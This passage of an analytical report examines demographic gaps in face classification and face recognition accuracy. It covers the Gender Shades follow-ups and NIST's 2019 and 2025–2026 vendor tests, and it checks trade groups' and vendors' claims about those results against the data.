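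*Two-Face* (2021) reports far larger gaps. Even on unaltered photos, the accuracy of Amazon's, Microsoft's and Megvii's products differed by 25 points or more between ethnic groups. Microsoft's had the best results overall but did worst on Black women. Across all the experiments, including those that applied filters to the photos, the largest gap was 93 points, between Latino men and Black women with Megvii's Face++. The gap for Face++ on the parliamentary portraits had been 3.6 points in 2018. Results on one photo set do not carry over to another. The 2021 studies could not measure how much the products had improved on these other photos because they had no results for the 2017 versions.

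The audits may also have missed part of the gap because Buolamwini and Raji left out every photo in which the classifier failed to find a face, the step it must complete before guessing sex. *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (2021) found error rates at this step of 9.7% for darker skin and 8.5% for lighter skin. The difference was larger among men aged 45 or younger, with 27 errors on darker-skinned men for every 20 on lighter-skinned men. If a product fails to find more of the darker faces, its score for guessing sex covers only those that were easier to detect.

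Other studies found errors outside the four groups in the first audit. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) describes a 2019 test of products from Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft. On average, the products correctly classified 98.3% of photos with the hashtag #woman, but they did worse on transgender people and could not classify non-binary people at all. More training photos cannot correct the failure on non-binary people, because the software has only two labels.

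In *My Kind of Woman* (2024), Amazon's classifier was the most accurate of the three tested, but it correctly classified 100% of women rated attractive and 89% of women rated unattractive. Skin color mattered less for Amazon's classifier than for the other two. The 2018 audit did not check for a gap between attractive and unattractive women, and it is hard to know whether the earlier versions had one.

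### How the products left the market

In June 2020, after the police killing of George Floyd and protests across the United States, all three companies restricted their face recognition products. IBM went furthest and stopped offering general-purpose software for recognizing or analyzing faces. Quartz's *Why IBM abandoned its facial recognition program* (2020) traced part of the background to the two audits. In its last test on the parliamentary portraits, IBM's gender classifier had an error rate of 17% for darker women. Because IBM then withdrew the classifier, no one can know whether the company could have matched Microsoft's improvement with another year or two of work.

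Amazon announced that it would pause police use of its face recognition for at least a year. Its gender classifier stayed available to other customers, so researchers could still test it in 2021 and 2024. Microsoft also stopped selling face recognition to US police in 2020, pending a federal law to regulate it. It kept its gender classifier, the product with the best record of closing its error gap, for longer. In 2022 it announced that it would withdraw the classifier because it no longer wanted to support a general-purpose system that "purports to infer emotional states, gender, age" and other traits. Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades* dates the retirement to 2023.

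The portraits are no longer available either. The Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, stopped distributing them because European privacy law now protects many of them. It planned to release the products' original classifications instead, which would let researchers reanalyze the 2017 results but not test a new product on the same faces. IBM therefore has two comparable measurements, from 2017 and 2018, and Microsoft's end in 2021.

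Research has also moved on to newer products. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) starts from the two audits but examines which sexes and skin tones image generators from Google and OpenAI produce when a prompt specifies neither. Its results concern representation, so they cannot extend the series on classification errors.

### How the claims held up

Microsoft's claim held up on the parliamentary portraits. The reduction for all women was at least as large as Microsoft claimed, and the test was too small to distinguish a fourteenfold reduction for darker women from a twentyfold one. Microsoft said correctly that it had significantly reduced the differences between groups, and it did not claim to have eliminated them. The 2021 results show that gaps remained on other photos, but they neither confirm nor refute the size of the improvement on those photos.

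IBM's claim was partly correct. Its product improved, but the tenfold gain depended on excluding the software's lower-confidence answers. For a customer who used every answer, errors on darker women would have fallen by half.

Amazon's finding of "no significant difference" did not hold for its classifier in general, since both 2021 studies found differences on other photos. Those studies tested later versions than Amazon had, so the original claim could be right only if the company had made the classifier less equal in the meantime. Amazon was probably correct in its narrower claim that the August 2018 results were out of date.

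Some critics of the technology have overstated its error rates. In 2025, *Fairness through Feedback* stated in the present tense that commercial classifiers misclassify up to 34.7% of dark-skinned women. It also applied the figure to Amazon and Clarifai, whose products Buolamwini and Gebru had not tested. The figure described IBM's software in the spring of 2017. IBM's new version had half that error rate by August 2018, and by 2025 neither IBM nor Microsoft offered a gender classifier.

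## The 2019 NIST report and the claim that the best systems showed no gap

Critics of the 2018 audit had one sound objection, which was that guessing a person's sex is not face recognition. In December 2019, NIST published a test of face recognition itself. Grother and colleagues ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people, and found error gaps in most of the algorithms. A few, however, had no detectable gap in one type of error. Within about two months, a think tank and a trade group were presenting that exception as a finding about the best face recognition in general.

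### What NIST found

The photos came from four US government collections: police mugshots, portraits from applications for immigration benefits, visa photos, and photos of travellers at border crossings. The border photos were lower in quality than the rest. Only the mugshots had race labels, so for the other collections NIST used country of birth and limited the analysis to 24 countries.

NIST calls a wrong match a false positive and a missed match a false negative, in both verification and identification. False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by less than a factor of 3. On the immigration portraits, people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia had the most false positives and Eastern Europeans the fewest. On US mugshots, American Indians had the most, and Black and Asian people also had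 raised rates. In verification, women had two to five times as many false positives as men, and children and the elderly had more of them than middle-aged adults did.

One of the more accurate algorithms in the test, from Imperial College London, had large gaps between groups. Grother and colleagues set its threshold so that it falsely matched white men's mugshots once in 10,000 comparisons. At that threshold, it falsely matched American Indian women 68 times in 10,000 and American Indian men 47 times. They compared the loss of security from a hundredfold increase in a group's false match rate to replacing a four-digit PIN with a two-digit one.

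False negatives followed a different pattern. On mugshots, Black people had the lowest rate, while Asian people and American Indians had higher rates. On the border photos, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had the highest rates. Grother and colleagues linked the difference to photo quality, since police take mugshots with equipment designed to photograph all skin tones well.

Some algorithms developed in China did not have elevated false match rates for East Asian faces, possibly because of the photos they were trained on. One of them, from Yitu, also had smaller gaps for West Africans. But algorithms from two other Chinese developers, Deepglint and Sensetime, had the usual gap for East Asians, and the few algorithms from South Asian developers did no better than others on South Asian faces.

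### The exception and the test behind it

The exception appears in the executive summary of NIST's report: "some developers supplied highly accurate identification algorithms for which false positive differentials are undetectable". A later passage names the developers Idemia, NEC, Aware, Toshiba, Tevian and Real Networks. On many measures, NEC's algorithm was the most accurate NIST had evaluated.

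An annex to the report, NIST's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019), describes the test. NIST built three databases of US mugshots of people aged about 20 to 40. The first held 800,000 Black men and 800,000 white men, the second 800,000 white men and 800,000 white women, and the third 500,000 Black men and 500,000 Black women. NIST then searched each database for 100,000 people from each group who were not in it. It used thresholds that produced false positives in 0.03%, 0.3%, 3% or 30% of searches for white men, and applied the same thresholds to the other groups.

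With many algorithms, Black women had about ten times as many false positives as Black men. With one of Idemia's algorithms, the rates for all the groups were "closely similar". The test was large enough to detect a modest gap at the 0.3% threshold, where white men would have about 300 false positives and a group with a rate a quarter higher would have about 375, a difference too large to be due to chance. At the strictest threshold, white men would have only about 30, so a group with 45 might differ by chance alone.

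A separate comparison of similarity scores also included Asian men and women and a database of 12 million people. None of the identification tests measured error rates for American Indians, the group with the most false positives when verification was tested on mugshots. They also left out children, older people and people photographed outside the US police system.

The result doesn't carry over to verification, because an identification algorithm can use scores from a whole database, while a verification algorithm compares only two photos. In an invented example, the closest stranger to a Black woman's photo scores 0.80 and the next few score about 0.78, while for a white man's photo the scores are 0.70 and 0.68. A fixed threshold of 0.75 produces a false positive only for the woman. If the algorithm instead uses the difference between the best score and the next few, the result is about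 0.02 for both. NIST did not explain each developer's method, but the false positive rates of the six developers' algorithms hardly changed with the size of the database, which is consistent with this kind of adjustment.

The exception also covered only false positives. Black men had slightly fewer false negatives than white men in most of the identification tests, but Grother and colleagues listed Aware, Idemia and Tevian among the exceptions to that pattern.

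### How the claim grew

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, responded on 27 January 2020 with *The Critics Were Wrong*, which stated that "the most accurate identification algorithms" had undetectable differences between demographic groups. ITIF had taken the 20 algorithms that missed the fewest people in an earlier NIST test and examined the ten for which NIST had published results by race and sex.

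Of NIST's six developers, only NEC supplied any of those ten systems. NIST had used another of the ten, from NTechLab, to illustrate a gap. ITIF acknowledged that at least six others produced more false positives for Black men than for white men at one threshold and fewer at another. Counting NTechLab's, at least seven of the ten therefore had a detectable difference.

ITIF ranked algorithms by their false negatives and assumed that the most accurate would also have the smallest gaps. But an algorithm can have very few false negatives while its false positives fall mostly on one group. Grother and colleagues noted that developers who entered NIST's tests had a strong incentive to reduce false negatives overall. An algorithm with a small gap in false positives can also miss more people than one with a larger gap. In NIST's charts, the better of Aware's two algorithms missed roughly 1% to 7%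 of the people it should have found, while one from the Chinese company Anke, which isn't on the list of six, missed about 0.2% to 0.5%.

ITIF made a similar case for verification, using 17 leading algorithms. It pointed out that they missed at most 0.49% of Black women and 0.85% of white men. The large gaps, however, were in false positives. ITIF reported that more than half of the 17 had false positive rates for Black men, Asian men and white women no more than three times the rate for white men, but this comparison left out Black, Asian and American Indian women, who had some of the highest rates. The 17 included the Imperial College algorithm, with its 68-fold gap.

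In February 2020, the Security Industry Association (SIA), a US trade group for security companies, published *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* (Parker, 2020). The paper correctly reported that six suppliers had identification algorithms with undetectable differences in false positives. But its list of key points said that "the most accurate technologies" had undetectable differences, without mentioning identification or false positives. It also quoted NIST's remark that the gaps were "much smaller" than in gender classification as though it covered all errors, but the remark came from the chapter on false negatives in verification.

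Parker added that the six included suppliers to the FBI and US border control. This was relevant, but NIST had tested prototypes, so a supplier's place on the list did not show that the version used at an airport had no gap. Judging by supplier is also risky, because a verification algorithm from Tevian, one of the six Parker cited, falsely matched about 1% of Somali pairs and 0.07% of Ethiopian pairs.

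By June 2021 company executives were using the finding too. A Biometric Update article about the views of Mary Haskett, chief executive of Blink Identity, described the best algorithms as having "almost undetectable" gaps in false positives. The Security Industry Association's *What Science Really Says About Facial Recognition Accuracy and Bias Concerns*, a page updated in July 2026, makes the broadest claim, stating that NIST found "differences in accuracy across racial groups" to be undetectable among the leading technologies.

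| Source | Systems | What was undetectable |
|---|---|---|
| Grother and colleagues, 2019 | Some identification algorithms | Gaps in false positives |
| ITIF, 2020 | The most accurate identification algorithms | Differences between demographic groups |
| Parker, 2020 | The most accurate technologies | Differences between demographic groups |
| Security Industry Association, 2026 wording | The leading technologies | Differences in accuracy across racial groups |

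### What 99.7% accuracy leaves out

The SIA's page also gives newer figures, from NIST's verification results of June 2026. It reports that accuracy for the top 60 algorithms varies only between 99.7% and 99.8% across Black men, Black women, white men and white women. Accuracy here means the true accept rate (1 − FNMR), the share of comparisons between two images of the same person that the software correctly accepts. The algorithms therefore wrongly reject 0.2% to 0.3% of these comparisons.

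The figures don't measure gaps in false matches. Suppose one threshold gives white men one false match per million comparisons and Black women ten. If the software also accepts 99.8% of genuine pairs in both groups, its "accuracy" is 99.8% for both, which doesn't show the tenfold gap. The association compares the groups at an equal false match rate of about one in a million, the same practice that Grother and colleagues had criticized in academic studies. The page repeatedly calls this one-in-a-million setting a false negative rate, which makes the omission harder to notice, although a note gives the correct definition.

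The Security Industry Association mentions that NIST publishes 12 measures of false match gaps for each vendor, but it gives none of their values. Biometric Update reported in July 2022 that the worst group's false match rate ranged from about 6 to over 300 times the geometric mean of all groups, compared with about 1 to 2 times for false non-matches.

Percentages close to 100 also make differences look smaller than they are. An algorithm that accepts 99.7% of genuine pairs wrongly rejects 50% more of them than one that accepts 99.8%. NIST's 2019 report gave error rates instead of success rates partly because readers stop noticing differences in the high nineties. Parker quoted that warning but used it to suggest that NIST's charts made small gaps look large.

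Within their limits, the SIA's figures show that false non-match rates on mugshots are low for all four groups. Each of the top 99 algorithms was least accurate for white men, which contradicts the common belief that face recognition always fails more often to recognize Black people.

### The dispute over Somali photos

The association also blames fraud for much of the gap that NIST reported in 2019. If one Somali had applied for visas under two names, the records would show two people, and NIST would have counted a correct match between the photos as a false one. According to the association, NIST later dropped the Somali data for this reason.

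Mislabelled records may have added some errors, but Grother and colleagues considered and rejected this explanation. Somalis also had high false match rates with Ethiopians, and a person with two identities would be unlikely to appear under both nationalities. The average similarity score between different Somalis was high as well, which a few duplicates could not cause.

NIST made about 1.7 million comparisons among photos of 1,974 Somali men, and the Imperial College algorithm falsely matched about 0.7% of them, or roughly 12,000. Even if every man had appeared under two names, the duplicates would explain only about 1,000 of these. Large gaps also remain when Somalia is excluded. When the same algorithm compared people of the same sex and country, its false match rate was about 50 times higher for Vietnamese faces than for Polish ones.

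### Where the trade groups had a point

Some coverage of NIST's report was as careless as the trade groups' summaries. ITIF objected to a *Telegraph* headline about "racist and sexist" facial recognition cameras that could lead to false arrests. NIST had not tested surveillance cameras, and its results differed greatly from one algorithm to another. Security Magazine quoted Patrick Grother, the lead author, as saying that it is "usually incorrect to make statements across algorithms", a warning that applied both to people who condemned the whole technology and to people who cleared it.

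NIST accepts algorithms from anyone, including small research groups, and ITIF noted that the worst had false negative rates as high as 99%. It was reasonable to object when journalists treated these algorithms as typical of products on sale. But stronger algorithms also had gaps, as the results for NTechLab and Imperial College show.

The SIA also objected, largely correctly, to the claim that African Americans were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. The hundredfold gaps came mainly from comparisons by country of birth. On US mugshots, where white men's false match rate was 0.01%, a hundredfold gap would mean a rate of 1%. By Parker's count, only 4 of 116 algorithms exceeded 1% for any group, and the worst-affected group was usually American Indian women. With the Imperial College algorithm, the false match rate was 10 times higher for Black women than for white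 men and 2.5 times higher for Black men.

Parker and ITIF both argued that such ratios matter less when the error rates are tiny. The argument is strongest for uses such as unlocking a door, where few impostors try and a rejected user can try again. ITIF also estimated how a leading algorithm would have handled San Diego's roughly 25,000 police searches in 2018. If half the people were in the database and the threshold allowed one false positive per 1,000 searches for people who weren't, the algorithm would have produced about 13 false positives and 33 false negatives. The estimate assumes photos as good as NIST's, and the total doesn't show which groups the 13 people came from.

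Parker's 1% benchmark is less convincing. A false match rate just below 1% would be nearly 100 times the rate NIST had set for white men, and far too high for searching a large database. He also wrote that US police had used face recognition for over a decade without a known mistaken arrest. Detroit police had wrongly arrested Robert Williams after a false match that January, but the case did not become public until June.

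Parker correctly noted that gaps in false positives don't affect the software's output in police searches that use no threshold. But by the same reasoning, the "undetectable" result is no reassurance about those searches.

The trade groups' strongest point was that the gaps were not inherent in the technology. Six developers' identification systems had no detectable gap in false positives, and some Chinese developers' verification systems did not have the usual gap for East Asian faces. Grother and colleagues also concluded from the Chinese results that high false match rates for East Asians were "not inevitable".

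### Verdict

The narrow claim was correct. In 2019, some identification algorithms had no detectable gap in false positives between young Black and white adults in US mugshots. ITIF's claim about the most accurate identification algorithms was partly correct, because it held for NEC but failed for at least seven of the ten algorithms ITIF examined. Parker's claim about the "most accurate technologies" was also only partly correct, because leading verification algorithms had large gaps.

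The SIA later misdescribed NIST's finding, which was about one type of error in one task. The SIA's accuracy figures support a claim of small gaps in false non-matches on mugshots, but not its conclusion that the evaluation "finds no evidence of demographic bias". NIST's results for nearly all the algorithms it tested on US mugshots did not support the claim that African Americans were up to 100 times more likely to be misidentified.

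NIST's report was also pessimistic about eliminating the gaps entirely. Grother and colleagues wrote that completely equal false match rates "will prove impossible", because some variation around the average will always remain, and that developers should aim for much smaller gaps instead. This forecast has no date, and it is a safe one if it means exact equality. It was harder to predict whether developers could make the gaps in verification too small to matter, and the results for the six identification algorithms could not show whether they would.

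## NIST's face recognition tests from 2018 to 2026

The 2019 report covered a single point in time, so it could not show whether the gaps were closing. Measuring that requires repeated tests under the same conditions, which NIST has run on algorithms that companies developed between 2018 and 2026. Accuracy has improved greatly over those years. The gaps in false matches have narrowed at some companies and widened at others. In 2025, they were still large among the most accurate algorithms.

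### How NIST compares algorithms submitted years apart

Developers send NIST their software, and NIST runs it on photos that the developers never see. NIST tests a version from 2025 on the same photos and under the same rules as one from 2020, so a difference in their results comes from the software. The Federation of American Scientists, which analyzed the results in 2026, considers NIST's tests perhaps the most stable source on how the error gaps have changed, because researchers elsewhere keep switching to new sets of photos.

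NIST uses different comparisons to measure the two types of error in verification. For false matches, it compares more than a billion pairs of high-quality portraits, each pair showing two different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. The two sexes, five age groups and five regions make 50 groups. For false non-matches, NIST makes more than a million comparisons between a high-quality portrait and a medium-quality photo of the same person from airport immigration, and it reports the rates by region of birth.

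Each developer has its own scale of similarity scores, so NIST sets a separate threshold for each algorithm. In the false match tests, NIST chooses the threshold that gives an overall false match rate of 0.00003, or about one in 33,000. The rates for individual groups can be well above this. With the most accurate algorithm in March 2025, even Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 had a false match rate of about one in 15,000. The overall rate is presumably lower because it also covers pairs of people who differ in age, sex or origin and are easier to tell apart.

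### Turning 50 error rates into one number

Comparing hundreds of algorithms is impractical when each has 50 error rates. NIST's July 2022 report *Summarizing Demographic Differentials* addressed this problem, and NIST's results page now gives several summary measures for each algorithm.

The simplest measure is the worst group's rate divided by the best group's, which leaves out the other 48 groups. NIST also divides the worst rate by the arithmetic mean and by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. The geometric mean of n rates is the nth root of their product, so one very high rate affects it much less than it affects the arithmetic mean. The Gini coefficient is the average difference between two groups' rates, taken over all pairs of groups, divided by twice the arithmetic mean. It is 0 when all groups have the same rate.

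The table applies these measures to two invented algorithms, each tested on four groups.

| | Algorithm A | Algorithm B |
|---|---|---|
| False matches per million comparisons, by group | 10, 10, 100, 1,000 | 5, 115, 500, 500 |
| Average | 280 | 280 |
| Worst / best | 100 | 100 |
| Worst / arithmetic mean | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Worst / geometric mean | 17.8 | 4.6 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.91 | 0.56 |

The two algorithms are equally unfair by the first ratio, but B looks nearly four times fairer by the ratio to the geometric mean. The fourth group is better off with B, because its rate is half as high, but the second and third groups are much better off with A. A vendor could truthfully call the two equally fair, or call B fairer, depending on the measure it chose. *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) describes research by the testing company Fime and academic partners, which similarly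 concluded that no single fairness measure can reliably assess these gaps.

NIST also publishes ratios for region, sex and age separately. To compare women with men, for instance, it takes the geometric mean of the women's rates over all 25 combinations of region and age, does the same for men, and divides one mean by the other. Every combination counts equally, however few people it contains.

### How much accuracy has improved

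The Federation reports that the error rate in verification fell threefold between 2020 and 2025. By January 2025 the best algorithm wrongly rejected 0.13% of pairs of photos of the same person, at a false match rate of 0.003%. In searches of a mugshot database, the error rate fell fivefold over the same period. The best algorithm there missed 0.05% of the people it should have found among 1.6 million mugshots, and returned false positives in 0.3% of searches for people who weren't in the database. NIST has found that errors halve about every two years over the long run, which would be a 5.7-fold reduction in five years. Mugshot searches roughly kept that pace, but verification improved more slowly.

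The best systems also miss few people in much larger databases. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2026) reports that the leading algorithm in NIST's identification test missed 0.15% of people in a database of over 10 million, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. It adds that false positives increase with database size, so larger-scale systems will have higher error rates.

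Patrick Grother, who runs the tests at NIST, gave a talk in June 2026 whose full title included the question of whether face recognition was "a solved problem". *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) illustrates the progress with two photos of John Lennon taken about five years apart. An NEC algorithm from 2014 gave the pair a score that 0.2% of pairs of different people would also reach, too weak for a match. Algorithms that Idemia and Paravision submitted in 2024 and 2025 gave scores that fewer than one in two million such pairs would reach. Grother also added a 2004 portrait of himself to a database of 12 million other people and searched for it with later photos. Leading algorithms could find it from a photo with his head turned 60 degrees around 2023, and from a full profile by 2026.

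These gains are real, but they depend on the type of photo. The Federation cites the best system for matching mugshots, which missed about one match in 500 on that task but about one in 30 when comparing visa photos with kiosk pictures. On easier photos, the leading systems had little room left to improve. Singal (2026) reported in August, in *NIST 1:1 results show facial verification accuracy race is tightening*, that the top algorithms were converging on the established verification tests and that competition was moving towards harder photos and differences between groups.

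### The gaps in March 2025

The Federation's figures for the size of the gaps are all ratios of false match rates from NIST's verification results of 5 March 2025.

| Groups compared | Algorithms | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| People born in West Africa / Eastern Europe | Most accurate algorithm | 17.42 |
| People born in West Africa / Eastern Europe | Average of the top ten | about 23 |
| Women / men | Average of the top ten | 4.6 |
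| People over 65 / aged 20 to 35 | Average of the top ten | 2.9 |
| West African women over 65 / Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 | Most accurate algorithm | 358 |

The first and last rows describe the same algorithm but measure different gaps. The ratio of 17.42 averages over both sexes and all ages, while 358 compares two narrow groups near opposite ends of the range. The second ratio is much larger because the effects of origin, sex and age multiply. The product of the three averages for the top ten is 23 × 4.6 × 2.9, or about 307, which is close to the 358 for the most accurate algorithm.

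In the last row, the false match rate is about one in 50 for the older West African women and one in 15,000 for the Eastern European men. The absolute gap, about two percentage points, is larger than usual. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* notes that the worst group's false positive rate is often more than 100 times the best group's, although the absolute differences are often below 1%.

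A gap of less than one percentage point can still matter when a system makes many comparisons. In his talk, Grother gave the example of a casino that checks 10,000 visitors a day against a list of 500 known cheats. With a false match rate of one in a million, the casino would get about five false alarms a day. If the visitors and the listed cheats all belonged to a group with a rate 23 times higher, it would get about 115 a day.

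NIST's first report, in 2019, found that women had two to five times as many false positives as men in verification. In 2025, the top ten algorithms' average ratio was 4.6, near the upper end of that range. The two figures cover different sets of algorithms, so some improvement is possible, but they provide no evidence that the most accurate software had solved the problem.

Gaps in false non-matches are much smaller in NIST's verification tests, except between age groups when the photos were taken many years apart. Grother showed results for a February 2024 Clearview AI algorithm that searched 1.6 million photos of air travellers. Among people whose stored photo dated from their early teens, it missed 15.5% of girls and 22.3% of boys ten years later. It was most accurate for people aged 30 to 60. Teenagers' faces change quickly, and Grother noted that some algorithms were much less affected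 by this than others.

### Which companies narrowed their gaps

To look for a trend, the Federation took the 20 systems with the best overall performance in March 2025, which came from 12 companies. Eight of those companies had submitted at least four versions over the years. For each of the eight, the Federation calculated how closely three ratios correlated with time: West Africans to Eastern Europeans, women to men, and people over 65 to people aged 20 to 35.

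They measured this with a correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1. A value near −1 means the ratio fell steadily from version to version, a value near 1 means it rose steadily, and a value near 0 means it had no clear direction. Toshiba, Idemia and ROC (Rank One Computing) had falling ratios on all three comparisons. SenseTime's gaps widened, and the other four companies had mixed results.

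The coefficient measures how consistent a trend is, not how large. If a company's ratio went from 20 to 19.9, 19.8 and 19.7 over four evenly spaced versions, the coefficient would be −1, although the gap had hardly changed. A change from 40 to 10, 15 and 8 would give only −0.79, although the gap had shrunk by four fifths. A gap described as "narrowed" in this analysis may therefore still be large.

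Four versions are also so few that even a correlation of 0.9 could easily be chance. If no company had a real trend and each coefficient was equally likely to be positive or negative, about one company in eight would still have three negative coefficients. The chance that at least three of the eight companies would do so is about 7%, and higher if a company's three ratios tend to move together. The result for Toshiba, Idemia and ROC is encouraging, but it isn't strong statistical evidence on its own.

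Brendan Klare, the chief scientist of a leading face recognition company, told the Federation that NIST's results had helped the company find and reduce particular gaps between racial groups. The Federation concludes that companies can reduce the gaps, but calls this evidence "certainly not definitive". SenseTime's gaps grew even though its algorithms were among the 20 best, which is a reason for caution about the wider field.

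### Why better accuracy need not shrink the false match gap

The Federation also makes the more optimistic claim that even where companies failed to reduce the relative gap, the absolute gap fell because the software became more accurate overall. This is true of false non-matches. If a new version cuts both groups' rates to a third, the absolute gap also falls to a third.

False matches are different because NIST sets a new threshold for each version of an algorithm, so that the overall false match rate is again 0.00003. A better algorithm separates genuine pairs from false ones more cleanly, but with the overall false match rate fixed, the improvement appears almost entirely in the false non-match rate, meaning that the algorithm wrongly rejects fewer people.

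A simple case with two groups of equal size shows what follows for the gap. Call the overall rate F and the relative gap r, and count only comparisons within each group. The two groups' rates must average F, so

lower rate = 2F / (1 + r)

absolute gap = 2F × (r − 1) / (r + 1).

The false non-match rate appears in neither formula. With F at 0.00003, or 30 false matches per million comparisons, the results are:

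| Relative gap | Lower group, per million | Higher group, per million | Absolute gap, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.9 | 57.1 | 54.3 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 54.5 | 49.1 |
| 3 | 15 | 45 | 30 |

The absolute gap can fall only if the relative gap falls, and it falls slowly at first. Halving the ratio from 20 to 10 reduces the absolute gap by only about a tenth. If the ratio rises, as SenseTime's did, the absolute gap rises too.

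NIST's real data are more complicated, because there are 50 groups and the overall rate seems to include pairs of dissimilar people. A new version that confuses dissimilar people less often could reach the same overall rate with a lower threshold, which could increase its false matches within groups. The absolute gap could therefore grow or shrink for reasons unrelated to the ratio, but greater accuracy gives no general reason to expect the gap to shrink in these tests. The Federation's claim holds for false non-matches but not for false matches at NIST's fixed threshold, although its own three ratios all measure false matches.

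The claim could still be true in practice if operators used the better software to reduce false matches. An operator who was content with the old rate of false non-matches could do this by raising the threshold. In the bell-curve example from the first section, group A had about 32 false matches per million comparisons and group B about 233, roughly seven times as many. Raising the threshold by three quarters of a standard deviation would cut these to about 1 and 11. The absolute gap would fall from about 200 per million to 10, but the relative gap would rise from about 7 to more than 10. Greater accuracy can therefore make false matches rare for everyone if operators choose to use it that way, though the ratio may get worse.

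### Results from December 2025 to September 2026

NIST's newest detailed figures are for identification. In a test described in slides dated 22 December 2025, algorithms used 858,098 high-quality photos from visa-type applications to search a database of about 350,000 people photographed at border crossings. NIST divided the people into eight groups by sex and region of birth. One algorithm's false positive rate was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and about 19 times as high for West African women. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

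Part of such a ratio can come from how many people of each group are in the database. It held 94,115 East Asian women but only 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women, and a larger group offers more chances of a false match. In an example from Grother's talk, group 1 has 20,000 people in a database and an FMR of one in 100,000, while group 2 has 80,000 people and an FMR of one in 10 million. If false matches occur only within groups, 20% of searches for group 1 produce a false positive, compared with 0.8% for group 2. These percentages differ by a factor of 25, rather than the factor of 100 between the FMRs, because group 2 has four times as many people in the database.

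The same reasoning gives a rough correction for NIST's figures. The database held 3.4 times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, so the ratio of 200 implies that a single comparison was roughly 60 times as likely to produce a false match for East Asian women. West African women were less than half as numerous as Eastern European women, so the correction raises their ratio from 19 to about 50 per comparison. This assumes that the algorithm compares the photo with each entry separately, which some algorithms don't do. NIST warns against applying the ratios to other databases.

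In 2025, one identification algorithm kept its gaps in false positives within a factor of three, while another had a gap of a factor of 200. Even with equal false match rates and separate comparisons, the database alone would have given East Asian women a ratio of 3.4. Very small gaps in false positives were therefore achievable in identification, as they had been for six developers in 2019. A buyer who picks an algorithm without looking at these results could get either one.

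In the June 2026 talk, Grother answered that a search will succeed "100% of the time" if the operator uses a recent leading algorithm, the person is in the database, and the stored photo is recent, unmanipulated and of reasonable quality. His remaining caveats included demographic differences, twins and deliberate attacks. *Session 1*, Liguori's (2026) summary of the conference session, described recognition as roughly solved in good conditions, with fairness and hard cases still open.

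For false matches, Grother used an algorithm that Innovatrics submitted in March 2023. At one fixed threshold, its false match rate was about one in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35, one in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or younger, and one in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. The highest rate is about 220 times the lowest. The algorithm was three years old by 2026, but Grother added that NIST's continuing tests still find such differences in most submitted algorithms. Grother advised buyers to avoid algorithms with large variations and to ask the developers to fix them. Grother (2024) had already listed the problem as unsolved for many developers.

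*NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reported that different companies now led the various tests in the September 2026 verification results, but the disparities between demographic groups remained.

Results from the next few years will be harder to compare because the participants are changing. Singal (2026) reported in *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality* that TrueSight Laboratories, a little-known American developer, rose rapidly up the identification rankings in September. Newcomers have no earlier versions from which to calculate a trend. Singal (2026) also reported, in *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*, that in October NIST began requiring new participants in the identification test to first meet a minimum standard in verification.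 This excludes the weakest newcomers, so the average gap among new entries could change even if no developer improves its software.

### Idemia's claims of fairness

Idemia, a French company that supplies identity systems to governments, cited NIST's results in 2022 and 2026 as evidence that its software was fair. NIST's tests are not a certification, so such a claim is the company's own interpretation and needs to specify the task, the type of error and the measure.

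Idemia has better evidence than most vendors. In 2019 one of its identification algorithms had nearly equal false positive rates for Black and white men and women in mugshots, and in the Federation's analysis all three of its verification ratios fell over time. These findings support a claim of progress up to March 2025, but not a claim that the software has no gaps, because the 2019 result covered one type of error in one task and the Federation's coefficients give only the direction of change. The Federation's analysis also ended too early to check a version from 2026. A claim to be the fairest vendor would depend on which of NIST's measures Idemia chose.

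### What the tests leave out

NIST uses region of birth because it has no records of ethnicity for these photos. It chose countries with little recent migration from other continents, but a country can still contain many ethnic groups. According to NIST's slides, the Hausa are the largest group in Nigeria but make up only 30% of the population. The ratio of 17 or 23 for West Africans also doesn't measure the gap between Black and white Americans. In 2019 the largest gaps came mainly from comparisons by country of birth, not from comparisons of Black and white people in US mugshots.

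That difference may partly explain why Klare's company finds a factor of only about 1.5 between racial groups in practice. The company may also use different thresholds, compare different pairs of people or have better software than the average of NIST's top ten. The estimate is a reason not to apply NIST's ratios directly to every customer, but too little evidence supports it for it to replace them.

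Mislabelled photos are unlikely to explain the largest gaps, just as duplicate records could explain only a small part of the Somali results in 2019. A few wrong labels would matter more for a group with very few real errors, and would make the relative gap between that group and others look smaller than it is.

Small group size is a more serious problem for the most extreme figures. There are fewer photos of West African women over 65 than of West Africans in general, so the estimate of their error rate is noisier. A few people who resemble many others can also account for a large share of a small group's false matches. The exact value of 358 is therefore less reliable than the averages for whole regions or for women and men.

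NIST's results are probably too favourable because it measures false matches on good portraits, whereas police often have a blurred face from a security camera. Grother showed that an image of only 32 by 24 pixels can get a high similarity score with a photo of a different person, and that false matches also increase when the head is turned. The Federation cites some evidence that gaps between groups grow as the task gets harder. Taking part is also voluntary, so companies that expect poor results can opt out.

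### Verdict

Face recognition has become far more accurate at both verification and identification, but the claim that its error gaps have been closing is only partly true. Absolute gaps in false non-matches have fallen along with the error rates. Of the eight companies with enough versions to compare, three reduced all three of their false match ratios, four had mixed results, and SenseTime's ratios rose. The ten most accurate algorithms in March 2025 still had an average false match ratio of about 23 between West Africans and Eastern Europeans.

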